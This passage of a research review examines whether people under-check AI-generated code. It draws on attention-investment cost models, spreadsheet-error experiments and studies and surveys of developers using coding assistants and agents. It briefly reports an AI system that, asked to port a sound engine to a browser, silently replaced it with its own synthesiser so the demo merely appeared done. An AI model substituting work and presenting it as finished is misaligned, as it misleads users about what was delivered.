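The check benefits people as a whole at any error rate above about 0.8%, but it still benefits the user only above 9%. Between those two rates, the user has no self-interested reason to check. Telling them the true error rate doesn't help, because they already know it. At a 5% error rate, they would check only if they bore more than 420 minutes of the 2,400-minute loss, or cared enough about the other people to count that much of it as their own.

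Better information can help when the error rate is higher. If the true rate is 15% and the user believes it is 5%, learning the true rate gives them a reason to check for their own benefit. The check is then worth 178.5 minutes to everyone combined, and most of that benefit goes to people the user may not have considered.

In their survey, Ko and colleagues mention a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in a spreadsheet formula. Whoever wrote the formula probably bore only a small part of that loss. Ko and colleagues also note that when people configure software to monitor non-critical medical conditions, mistakes can cause unnecessary pain to those who rely on it. Applying the wider standard means weighing such harm against the checker's time, and Blackwell's model doesn't provide a way to do this because attention units don't measure pain.

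Counting other people's losses doesn't always make a precaution worthwhile, either. Herley reports that banks absorbed almost all the money their customers lost to online fraud, so customers had little to gain from following security advice. But even counting the banks' direct losses, much of the advice cost more than it could save. If users spent a minute a day reading web addresses to spot fake sites, their time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from those sites. Herley's comparison leaves out damage to the banks' reputations and the cost of extra support calls, so it somewhat understates what good advice might be worth.

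### Harder cases

Ko and colleagues report that programs their authors regarded as "throw away" often stay in use for a long time. On CoScripter, a service for automating and sharing web tasks, people regularly copied scripts as starting points for new ones, even when the original authors had never intended it. Later fixes to an original script did not reach the copies.

This makes it hard to say whether the author checked too little. Suppose a script has a 15% chance of containing an error that never affects its author's own data. There is a 10% chance that colleagues will copy the script, and if they do, they will lose 2,400 minutes to any such error. A check takes 10 minutes and is worth nothing to the author, but it is worth 16.5 minutes to everyone together. If everyone's time counts, the author should check, even if nobody ends up copying the script, because that standard depends on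 the risk at the time of the decision.

But it would be better still to wait until someone copies the script. A check at that point is worth 178.5 minutes and is needed only one time in ten, so the expected net saving is about 17 minutes, compared with 6.5 for checking at the start. The author can therefore reasonably skip the check as long as somebody makes it later. But nobody might, because the author may not know about the copying and the colleagues may assume that the author has already checked.

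Many small errors can add up to a large loss even when checking each script separately isn't worthwhile. But if the errors share a cause, one check can cover all the scripts. Suppose twenty scripts rely on the same assumption about how dates are written, and there is a 5% chance that the assumption is wrong. If it is, the user will lose 30 minutes on each script, while a single 20-minute repair would fix them all. The check saves an expected 0.25 minutes for one script but 14.5 minutes for all twenty, enough to justify the 10 minutes it takes. A user who considers the scripts one at a time will skip this worthwhile check, even if their estimates are all correct.

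Small losses are also easy to overlook when they fall on many people. An error that wastes one minute for each of 2,400 customers wastes 40 hours in total, as much as an error that wastes a colleague's whole working week. But each customer has little reason to complain about a lost minute, so the person who generated the code may never hear about the error.

Some users can't judge the stakes. Someone who asks for a web form to collect customers' addresses may not know that a mistake could expose the addresses to strangers. Even among the professional developers surveyed by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

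A user who takes their uncertainty about the stakes seriously has a reason to check. Suppose they think a missed error has a 90% chance of losing them 30 minutes and a 10% chance of losing them 2,400 minutes. The average loss is 267 minutes, and at a 15% error rate the 10-minute check would save about 18.5 minutes. Asking someone who knows the stakes might be better still, and would be prospecting in Blackwell's sense. A user who never thinks of the severe outcome has no reason to do either. They check too little given the true figures, but they aren't necessarily careless, since they may have had no warning that there was anything to find out.

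### Could the model be wrong about anything?

A serious objection to the model is that some set of estimates will fit almost any choice. Ko and colleagues imagine an administrator at a small art museum deciding whether to adopt a tool that finds spreadsheet errors. If she adopts it, she must have expected it to save her trouble. If she doesn't, she must have expected it to take too long to learn. If the estimates are chosen afterwards in this way, the model can explain any amount of checking, so it doesn't predict how much people will check.

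The model still predicts that people will check more when checking gets easier or errors would harm them more, and less after a run of clean results. An experiment that changes one of these factors at a time can therefore provide evidence against the model.

This reply holds only if the experimenter avoids two problems. First, one person's failure to respond is weak evidence against the model, because they may be far from the threshold. Halving the time the check takes in the base example lowers the threshold from 9% to 4.5%, but under the model someone who expects errors 1% of the time still wouldn't check. The experimenter therefore has to study a group of people whose estimates vary. Second, higher stakes might lead people to discard the code and do the job by hand. The experimenter has to count these cases separately, because the resulting fall in checking could be consistent with the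 model.

A change meant to affect one estimate may also alter another. If a tool adds a prominent button for checking code, users may take it as a sign that the code is unreliable and check more for that reason. Asking people for their estimates before they choose would help separate the effects. It would also allow a more direct test, because researchers could use the inequality to predict each person's choice and could no longer pick the estimates to fit the choice.

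Even a successful test of this kind would not show that people check too little. If users go from checking 5% of their scripts to checking 10% when checks get easier, they have behaved as the model predicts, but both rates could still be too low or too high. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often the unchecked scripts were wrong, how much harm the errors did and to whom, and how many of the errors a check would have caught.

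## An early application: persuading spreadsheet users to check formulas

Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State University applied the attention investment model to checking almost two decades before AI coding tools came into wide use. The group wanted spreadsheet users to find more of the mistakes in their formulas. One of the group's tools was the assertion, a rule that a cell's value must satisfy, such as "0 to 8". After a user enters an assertion, the software warns them whenever the value breaks it.

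Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003), in *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, wrote that Blackwell's model suggests users will not want to enter assertions. Users first have to work out what an assertion does and how to write one, while the benefit, finding an error, may not become clear until long afterwards. They also risk wasting the effort or leaving the spreadsheet in a state that is hard to recover from.

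Ruthruff and Burnett (2005), in *Six Challenges in Supporting End-User Debugging*, made the same argument about tools that highlight the cells most likely to contain a mistake. These tools add the risk that the user will look for mistakes in correct formulas. The user may also have to invest attention several times before seeing any benefit.

Both predictions are about whether people will adopt an unfamiliar way of checking. Someone who never writes an assertion may still check a total by adding up the column on a calculator.

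### Surprise, explanation and reward

Wilson and colleagues concluded that the software had to make people curious about assertions and show them the benefit from the start. They called their method surprise-explain-reward and built it into Forms/3, a research spreadsheet language. Their main example is a spreadsheet that calculates an employee's weekly pay. It has a cell for each weekday's hours and another for their total. An employee can be credited with 0 to 8 hours a day, but the software hasn't been given this limit.

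The surprise comes when the user presses the "Help Me Test" button, which searches for input values that would test more of the spreadsheet. If it tries 0 and −1 for Monday's hours, it displays "−1 to 0" next to the cell as a guess at an assertion. This is a bad guess, since hours worked can't be negative. The researchers wanted most guesses to be bad because a worse guess is more surprising. They drew on psychological research suggesting that people who notice a gap in their knowledge become curious and try to close it.

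Users can hover the mouse over the guess to read a short explanation that it came from the computer's testing and that correcting it will protect the cell against bad values. The wording is tentative because earlier research had found that some users think the computer is always right.

The user gets the reward after changing the guess to "0 to 8". The cell still contains the −1 from the test, so the software immediately circles it in red. From then on, the button enters only values within the permitted range.

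Assertions can also expose a wrong formula. The software uses the formula and the range for each day to calculate a range for the total. Five days of 0 to 8 hours should give 0 to 40, but the formula in the example adds Tuesday twice, so the calculated range is 0 to 48. If the user has entered "0 to 40" for the total, the software circles the two conflicting ranges. The user can then find the mistake even if they hadn't noticed a wrong total.

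In the checking inequality reconstructed from Blackwell's model, a guessed assertion reduces the attention a check requires, because the user can edit the guess instead of starting from scratch. The red circles may raise the user's estimates of the detection rate and the chance of an error. The inequality doesn't account for curiosity, except where it leads the user to prospect.

### What the students did

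The researchers tried the method on 16 business students. Each student had 35 minutes to test and correct a spreadsheet that calculated grades and 22 minutes for one that calculated weekly pay. The students had not written the formulas themselves. They were given spreadsheets that already contained errors and descriptions of what each spreadsheet was supposed to do. A tutorial introduced the Help Me Test button but did not mention assertions.

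Fifteen of the 16 students entered at least one assertion, and 14 did so in both tasks. They entered 279 assertions, 95% of which matched the ones the researchers had worked out beforehand. In the first task, students made 74% of their assertions by editing the software's guesses. In the second, they still used assertions but had largely stopped needing the guesses. They made only 33% of their assertions by editing guesses, and the average time before a student's first assertion fell from over 13 minutes to under 4.

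Students successfully corrected the formula concerned after 48 of the 93 red circles that appeared. They might have found some of these errors without the circles. Their ratings of their own performance correlated moderately with their actual results, with rank correlations of 0.66 for weekly pay and 0.52 for grades.

This is good evidence that software can get people to use an unfamiliar check, but weak evidence for the attention investment model. The model suggested that people would not bother with assertions if the software just offered them. Testing that would have required a comparison group who had assertions but no surprising guesses, and every student had both. The researchers also didn't ask the students beforehand how much effort they expected assertions to take or save, so either result could have fit the model.

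The students had also agreed to spend the session testing spreadsheets, so entering an assertion took their attention away from other ways of testing, but not from their own work. An office worker with a budget to finish has more to lose by stopping to investigate a strange number.

An earlier experiment did have a comparison group but was designed to answer a different question. In a study of 59 participants, Burnett, Cook, Pendse and colleagues (2003) found that end users with assertions corrected spreadsheets more accurately and efficiently than those without (*End-User Software Engineering with Assertions in the Spreadsheet Paradigm*). Computer scientists had added the assertions beforehand, according to Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a list of the group's studies. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of check finds errors, which is the fourth premise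 of the argument about under-verification, but not that people would make the effort to set it up.

### Quiet alerts and pop-ups

The red circles and guesses were quiet alerts, which a user could ignore until a convenient moment. The group next asked whether forcing people to look would be better. Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging*, gave 22 new students the same tutorial and spreadsheets, but added a pop-up message at each alert that the students had to dismiss before continuing. Each student saw 46 pop-ups on average. The researchers compared these students with the 16 from the earlier study.

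| Measure | Quiet alerts | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about assertions answered correctly | 67% | 46% |
| Assertions entered that were correct | 95% | 95% |
| Errors fixed per minute, first spreadsheet | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Errors fixed per minute, second spreadsheet | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Formula edits per student, second spreadsheet | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Uses of Help Me Test per student, second spreadsheet | 10.9 | 16.5 |

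The students who saw pop-ups understood assertions less well than those with quiet alerts, and fixed errors more slowly on the second spreadsheet. Only the students with quiet alerts could judge with any accuracy how many errors they had corrected. The researchers had expected the pop-ups to teach people more, since each explanation appeared just when it was relevant.

The two groups performed about the same number of actions, but the pop-ups seem to have changed which ones. Students who saw pop-ups asked for test values more often and edited fewer formulas. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the interruptions kept clearing the students' short-term memory, which pushed them towards actions that involve one cell at a time. Tracing an error through several formulas requires remembering more.

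By some measures, the students with pop-ups did at least as much testing as the other students, but they corrected fewer errors. In the reconstructed inequality, insisting that people check can increase the number of checks but lower the chance that each one finds an error.

The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. They ran the sessions with quiet alerts in the summer of 2002 and those with pop-ups a year later. A questionnaire showed no significant difference in the students' backgrounds, but the groups may have differed in ways it didn't cover.

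In *Impact of high-intensity negotiated-style interruptions on end-user debugging* (2006), Robertson, Lawrance and Burnett then tested alerts that were larger, blinked or came with text, but that students could still ignore. The 15 students who saw them answered 43% of the questions about assertions correctly, close to the result for pop-ups. These students had less spreadsheet experience than the earlier groups, though a statistical check gave no sign that this explained the result.

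### Errors and overconfidence

The Oregon State researchers assumed that spreadsheet users check too little. Much of the evidence they cited comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines several sets of inspections, most by commercial auditors, that found errors in 94% of 85 spreadsheets in actual use. In 14 laboratory studies with 967 participants working alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong.

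Small error rates per cell add up. If a result depends on 25 cells, and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 63%. One field study that Panko cites found errors in only 0.9% of cells, although its inspectors spent about three hours on each spreadsheet, while others had spent a week. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one error in 25 cells is 20%.

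These figures don't settle how much checking is worthwhile. An error in a spreadsheet may not matter, and firms may send auditors the spreadsheets they are most worried about. Panko recommends spending 20% to 40% of development effort on testing, based on error rates and software industry practice, but he doesn't compare that effort with the losses it would prevent. According to *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), nobody had closely observed people making spreadsheet errors at work, and laboratory results may not apply there.

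The evidence of overconfidence bears more directly on the model, because it concerns users' own estimates. In the first experiment in Panko (2008), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, 35 students working alone each built an income statement. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. Panko later showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet. Well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

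Underestimating the chance of an error this badly can change which checks seem worthwhile. By the earlier thresholds, trying test inputs is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above about 9%, and reading every line when it is above 23%. Someone who put the chance at 18% would only try test inputs. If the true chance is 86%, they should also read every line.

In a second experiment, Panko tried to correct the estimates. He told 28 students what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same two tasks, and told 27 others nothing. Before starting, the warned students put their chance of an error at 56% on average, against 37% for the others. Seven of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the others. This fits the model's prediction that people take more care when errors seem more likely, but the numbers are small. Panko also did not measure checking,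 so the warned students may have worked more carefully from the start rather than checked more.

Panko takes the second experiment as further evidence of overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence than the first because he asked students about each spreadsheet separately and then counted how many had got both right. After finishing, the warned students estimated, on average, a 43% chance of an error in each spreadsheet. If the two risks were independent, that would imply a 68% chance of getting at least one spreadsheet wrong, not far below the actual 75%. The unwarned students' average estimate of 31% would imply a 52% chance, but 93% of them got at least one wrong, so they were still clearly overconfident.

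The students' estimates also depended on what Panko asked them about. They put the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average. For the shorter task, which had 25 cells, that implies a 96.5% chance of at least one error, far more than they expected for a whole spreadsheet. Researchers who want to predict from people's estimates whether they will check therefore have to decide which estimate to ask for.

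Experience may not correct such estimates. Panko points out that people who skip testing finish sooner and avoid a tedious job, and may never hear about the errors they missed. Catching a few errors can also make them more confident. In the second experiment, the students' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they built the spreadsheets to 38% afterwards.

### Different users, different rewards

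People also differ in how much effort they expect a check to take. Ko and colleagues suggest that a teacher may decline to learn a testing tool because the benefit is unclear, or because they doubt they will succeed with it. A financial analyst who would otherwise process thousands of transactions by hand may see more reason to learn a new technique.

They also describe a study of spreadsheet debugging in which women were less confident than men that they could do the task. The women were less likely to use unfamiliar debugging features, and said they feared that learning them would take too long. Yet they understood the features as well as the men did. They may therefore have avoided a useful check because they overestimated how long it would take to learn. The women relied on editing formulas instead, and introduced more new errors than the men.

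In Forms/3, users could tick a cell when they judged its value correct. The cell's border then moved from red towards blue, and a progress bar showed how much of the spreadsheet they had tested. Ko and colleagues report that rewards of this kind improved people's understanding and performance, even when the rewards had no effect on the spreadsheet itself. But users could also turn every cell blue by ticking them all without looking at the values. In laboratory studies, users did this too rarely to cancel out the benefits.

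A progress bar that counts users' judgements can show that checking is complete when errors remain, whether users ticked values carelessly or made honest mistakes. Ruthruff and Burnett report that 4.3% of users' judgements about values were wrong in one study and nearly 25% in another. Ko and colleagues report that, across several such studies, people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

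### From formulas to generated code

Like someone given AI-generated code, the students in the Oregon State studies had to judge whether formulas they had not written matched a description of what the formulas should do. Their willingness to enter assertions therefore didn't depend on having written the formulas.

*Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) describes the tool's intended user as someone who builds a spreadsheet from a mental model of how it should work. The user expresses that model in both the formulas and the assertions, so a conflict between them reveals a mistake in one or the other. With generated code, the user may supply only the assertions, which could make the comparison more informative. Someone who writes both and wrongly believes that employees can work 10 hours a day may put that mistake into both, but generated code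 is less likely to contain it.

This advantage shrinks if the machine also writes the assertions, as tools that generate tests alongside code now can. If an AI system has misunderstood the request, the code and the assertion may agree because both contain the same error. The assertion may also no longer surprise the user, who can see that "−1 to 0" is wrong for Monday's hours but may accept a plausible range without thinking about it.

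Overconfidence may also work differently with AI-generated code. Panko's students were judging their own work, and finding errors along the way seems to have reassured them. Someone who receives finished code hasn't had that experience, and may trust a machine more or less than themselves. Another source of overconfidence probably does apply to generated code. Ko and colleagues report that people become more overconfident when they immediately see the values a program computes but get no feedback on whether those values are correct. A user whose generated script runs on the first attempt is in the same situation.

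The students' knowledge of what the program should do may be the hardest part of the study to carry over to AI-generated code. The researchers gave them a complete description, and people who write their own formulas have to decide many of the details as they go. Someone who asks an AI for a payroll script in one sentence may never have decided how it should treat a shift that runs past midnight. They can't write an assertion for that case, or recognise a wrong answer, until they decide.

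## How much checking people do in practice

The argument that people will check generated code too little assumes that checking takes a noticeable amount of attention. Researchers have timed programmers, watched them work and asked them what they do, but each method has limits. Timing measures how long people looked at code, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake in it. People's own reports may not match what they do. Most of the evidence comes from professionals, who know more about code than end-user programmers and often have more to lose from a mistake.

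### The first reports

*What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes an early study of end users, published the same year, in which 20 data analysts used GridBook, an experimental spreadsheet where people write formulas in ordinary English. The analysts could see their request, the generated formula and the result, but they relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result. They also said that the generated formulas were hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language. In terms of the checking inequality, reading a formula took a lot of effort and had an uncertain detection rate, while glancing at the result took almost no effort. These findings describe how the analysts checked, but don't measure how long they spent or how many mistakes they missed.

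For evidence on professionals, Sarkar and colleagues used blog posts and online discussions about tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Many of the writers reported that checking had become the bottleneck. One complained that having to check the code cancelled out any time saved. Some accepted only very short suggestions, because longer ones took more effort to evaluate than they saved.

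One programmer's account resembles the earlier example of a newcomer who stops checking after a run of clean results. After a bad experience in the first week, the programmer accepted no more than one line at a time. The programmer relaxed because the suggestions were then right so often, but became cautious again after another mistake. These accounts are self-reports from people who chose to write about the tools and who may have had stronger feelings or worse luck than most.

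Sarkar and colleagues expected the tools to improve, and asked whether end users could be persuaded to spend the time they saved on testing or learning about their programs. One obstacle they saw was that end users concentrate on the task at hand and have little attention left for testing. The checking inequality gives another reason for doubt, because it has no term for time saved earlier. A 10-minute check that is expected to save only 5 minutes is still a poor investment for someone who has just saved an hour. Spare time would matter only if it made those 10 minutes less valuable to the user.

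### How long checking takes

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed early measurements, in *Reading Between the Lines*. They gave 21 programmers at a large organisation a short task to complete with Copilot, such as writing a small statistical model. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they were doing at each moment, choosing from 12 activities.

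Thinking about and verifying suggestions took more time than any other activity, at 22.4% of the average session. It took at least 10% for all but one of the programmers. Double-checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. The programmers labeled their own activities, but they did so from recordings made minutes earlier, so the labels are more reliable than a general impression of their habits.

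Programmers also often accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, for example to see where a series of suggestions was leading. They went on to verify the suggestion straight after accepting it 53% of the time. Counting these later checks raised the average verification time for such suggestions from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers edited these suggestions 53% of the time, compared with 18% for suggestions they had verified before accepting. Accepting code is therefore poor evidence that someone has finished checking it, or that they won't check it later.

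When programmers verified a suggestion before accepting it, they spent about 7 seconds on average, including any second look. Suppose such a check finds half of all errors and the suggestion has a 10% chance of containing one. The check is then worthwhile if dealing with a missed error later would take at least 140 seconds longer than dealing with it now. Checks like these can easily save more time than they take, even though together they take up a fifth of the session.

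*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

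The researchers labelled the developers' screen recordings at roughly 10-second intervals. On 44 tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, which would be about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the trial. The share of time spent checking AI code could be higher or lower, because the 9% includes corrections as well as checks and leaves out testing, which the researchers labelled separately.

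The gap between 9% and 22% isn't evidence that checking declined between 2022 and 2025, because the settings differed. Copilot kept offering suggestions during short exercises, whereas the developers in the METR trial decided when to use AI and had plenty of other work to do within each task. They also had good reasons to be careful, since they knew the code well, a colleague usually reviewed their changes, and they would probably have to deal with any mistakes later.

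The trial is partial evidence on whether people reinvest saved time. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and some of the difference went into reviewing AI output. But the tasks took longer overall, so no time was saved.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) also offers a rare clue to how well developers check their work. It examines how long they spent fixing code after a colleague had reviewed it, which is the closest thing in METR's data to a count of the mistakes they missed. They spent an estimated 5.2 minutes more per task on these fixes with AI, but the uncertainty runs from 0.6 minutes less to 12.1 minutes more, so the data are compatible with no difference. Colleagues may also send work back for reasons other than errors, such as style.

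METR (2026) has since reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025. It estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate clearly differs from zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. The update gives no new figure for time spent checking, so the 9% applies to the tools of early 2025.

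Timing tasks has also become a worse way to measure attention. Some developers in the second trial did unrelated work while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken them. A recorded hour might include ten minutes of attention to the agent's work.

The first premise is well supported for professionals, at least for the tools that researchers have timed. Neither study timed end users. They may spend longer on each check because they have to work out what the code means, or much less time because they don't try to understand it.

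### People who barely read the code

In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by conversation while paying little attention to the code. *Vibe Coding*, a research review by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), describes it as validating results by running the code instead of reading it. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the user doesn't read the code at all. Studies of vibe coders can therefore show what people do instead of reading code, but not how common it is to leave code unread, since the definition picks out people who do so.

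*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, 2025) draws on 518 of practitioners' first-hand accounts from 101 sources. Many practitioners described skipping tests, using the output unmodified or asking the AI to check its own work. Asking the AI takes very little attention, so it may replace a better check, just as a quick run of the code may. The accounts are self-reports, and people may be more likely to write about major successes or failures than about ordinary work.

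In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) compared end users and professionals more directly by surveying 162 vibe coders, divided equally into non-developers, novice developers and professionals. The only respondents who said they never checked AI-generated code before using it were non-developers, while about 45% of the professionals said they always checked it. Yet the three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality.

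The researchers call this a possible "perception–action gap", meaning that people recognise the risks but differ in their ability to respond to them. The checking inequality predicts the same pattern without assuming that anyone is careless. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone expects a consequential error 15% of the time and that catching one saves 220 minutes. A professional who can read the code in 10 minutes and find half of the errors saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 9%, and so reads it. A non-developer who needs 40 minutes and would find only a quarter of the errors saves time only if that chance is above 73%, and so doesn't. In the survey, less experienced users did report more difficulty understanding the code when something went wrong.

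The professionals also used vibe coding more often for work, where mistakes may do more harm and employers may require checks, and this could explain the difference. A survey taken at one time can't separate these influences, and it records only what people say they do. A non-developer who doesn't read the code hasn't necessarily checked too little, because trying the program on cases where they know the right answer might work better for them.

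Running the program can leave serious mistakes undetected. Sam Aaron, who develops music software, told the trade publication LeadDev that he had asked an AI system to make an existing sound engine run in a web browser (*Shipping faster, thinking less?*, 2026). Half an hour later he had a demonstration that played sound, but the system had replaced the engine with a synthesiser of its own. Anyone who had only listened for a sound would have thought the task was done.

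Aaron still vibe codes rough prototypes, without caring about the quality of their code, then learns from them and throws them away. When he builds the final version, he works slowly and verifies every step. This is the selective checking that Blackwell's model predicts. It suggests that "vibe coder" may be a better label for how someone is working at the moment than for the person. A survey of people's usual habits can easily miss these differences between tasks.

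In LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that much of the extra code AI makes possible is disposable software that nobody would otherwise have written. He asks whether people are equally casual with systems that matter. He describes an assignment in which students had to fix a security flaw with the help of a coding assistant. The assistant proposed a convincing solution that didn't work, and about 80% of the students lost marks because, in Kästner's view, they believed it. The lost marks don't measure how much checking the students did, since someone could have studied the solution for an hour and still been convinced.

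### Professionals who supervise coding agents

Experienced developers appear to work differently. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that those observed for the study avoided pure vibe coding. When they added features, they planned the work themselves or revised an AI-drafted plan, then reviewed the output meticulously. Observation is better evidence than a questionnaire, although developers may take more care when watched. The study doesn't establish how many errors their reviews caught.

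Coding agents can make such reviews harder. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they understood code less well when they hadn't written it. "I can review my code much faster," one explained. They also had to review the code again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the program.

Having to review repairs need not discourage the first review. If every repair in the base example needs another 10-minute review, it takes 30 minutes instead of 20, and the threshold for the first check rises only from 9.1% to 9.5%. But the second review is a separate decision. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the correction has broken something else, then under the inequality they should skip it. A developer who followed the rule could therefore examine an agent's first attempt closely and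 accept its corrections without review. The developers in the interviews felt they needed to look at everything again, perhaps because they had found agents' corrections to be riskier than that.

The quantity of code also makes checking difficult. Among about 200 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. When reviewing agents' code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 53% focused on understanding the general approach. Only 20% said they logged or audited what the agents had done along the way, as distinct from approving actions in advance. These answers are self-reported and don't show how long developers spent checking.

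Review work can build up quickly. At Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, engineers submitted about twice as many pull requests (proposed changes that others review before they become part of the program) as a year earlier, according to LeadDev's April 2026 article. The company had about 40% more engineers, so each submitted about 43% more pull requests on average. If every review took as long as before, an engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing would need more than seven. Honeycomb requires a human to review every change, and a large backlog had formed.

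Michels and colleagues cite a far larger increase in review time, of 441%, based on data from software teams' own tools. But if this counts the time from submitting a change to approving it, the change may have spent most of that time waiting in a queue. The increase would then suggest that reviewers were short of attention, not that they gave each change more of it.

Records of what happens to agents' code avoid the weaknesses of self-report, but it is hard to tell from them how much checking developers did. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises two other studies of such records. In one, of 11,579 sessions, developers left some of the work of understanding and validating code to the agent. In the other, of 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the code agents wrote remained in the final commits, the versions developers saved to a project's history.

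An agent may replace its own code before anyone looks at it, so this figure doesn't show that developers examined the code and rejected more than half of it. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of similar records, therefore uses two measures. One divides the surviving lines by all the lines the agent wrote, and the other divides them by the lines present when the agent finished. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, rewrites 50 of them, and the developer then deletes 10. The 90 surviving lines are 60% of the 150 the agent wrote and 90% of the 100 present when it finished.

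Even the second measure doesn't show how much developers checked. A developer who keeps every line may have read them all and found nothing wrong, or may not have looked. Deleting lines is better evidence of attention, but a developer may delete them after changing their mind about what they wanted.

### Distrust and checking

The most widely quoted figures come from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work in the past year, most of them software engineers. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, so it has an interest in showing that developers leave too much code unchecked. The report ends with a chapter on the tool's benefits.

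How Sonar grouped the answers matters more than its interest in the results. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point scale. The 96% is everyone who did not "completely agree" that they trusted AI code to be correct, including those who somewhat agreed. The 48% is only those who "completely agreed" that they always checked it. About another 27% somewhat agreed that they always checked, and around 14% disagreed. In the headline of its press release, Sonar (2026) said that only 48% "verify" AI output. Leaving out "always" makes people who usually check look like people who never do.

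At least 48% of respondents must have neither fully trusted AI code nor completely agreed that they always checked it, because the groups who gave each of these answers are too large to overlap any less. The two answers are compatible. Someone who expects a consequential error 5% of the time doesn't fully trust the code, but in the base example would still be right to skip the check. Complete trust would require an estimate of zero, so the same is true of anyone whose estimate is between zero and the 9% threshold. Someone who checks selectively also couldn't say that they always check.

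Other surveys of professionals have produced figures between 45% and 75%, depending on what they asked.

| Source | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Reading every line of AI-generated code | 75% |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | About 200 users of coding agents | Inspecting the changed lines | 56% |
| Sonar | 1,149 professionals | Completely agreeing that they always check before committing | 48% |
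| Fawzy and colleagues | 54 professional vibe coders | Always checking before use | About 45% |

These differences don't show a trend. Reading every line is a far more demanding standard than "checking", yet the share of developers who reported it is the highest, probably because those 16 developers worked on mature projects with strict quality rules. Someone who ran a program once could truthfully tell Sonar they had checked it. People may also overstate how careful they are, especially when asked about their professional duties.

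Code may also be checked after the point that Sonar asked about, since a developer might commit it and leave a colleague or an automated tool to find the mistakes. In the same survey, 57% said their teams reviewed AI-generated code with static analysis, which examines code for known kinds of problem without running it. Whether this works depends on which mistakes each check can find.

Sonar's results do add support to the first premise. When developers compared reviewing AI-generated code with reviewing colleagues' code, 38% said the AI-generated code took more effort and 27% said it took less. Among those with ten years' experience or less, 40% said it took more effort, compared with 29% of those with over twenty years. This fits the idea that checking takes more effort for people who know less about code, although even the least experienced group were professionals.

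The press release goes further and suggests that developers are using the time they save on writing code to review and debug it. This would be a hopeful answer to Sarkar and colleagues' question, but Sonar's evidence doesn't establish it. Frequent and occasional users of AI both spent about a quarter of the week on what Sonar calls toil, tasks that hold developers back or frustrate them. Toil includes much besides checking, such as tidying up old code. Sonar also compared different people, so the results don't show how anyone's week changed after they began using AI.

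None of these studies alone shows that people check too little. Those that timed or observed people didn't establish what further checking would have found, and the surveys didn't measure how likely people thought an error was or how serious the consequences would be for them. In Sonar's survey, 88% of respondents said their teams used AI for experiments and prototypes, and 58% said their teams used it for business-critical services. But the survey's question about checking covered all of this work together, so the answers don't show whether developers checked critical services more often than prototypes.

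## Whether checking responds to cost, stakes and trust

Developers who leave code unread may have judged that reading it would take more attention than it saved, or they may simply have deferred to the AI, which is automation bias. Under the attention investment model, how much they check should change with the effort required, the stakes and their experience with the AI. If automation bias is the cause, they will neglect checks that take almost no effort, even when they know what is at stake.

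Both accounts predict that people will check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. A low rate of checking therefore doesn't support one account over the other, and experiments are more useful evidence.

### Changing the effort and the reward

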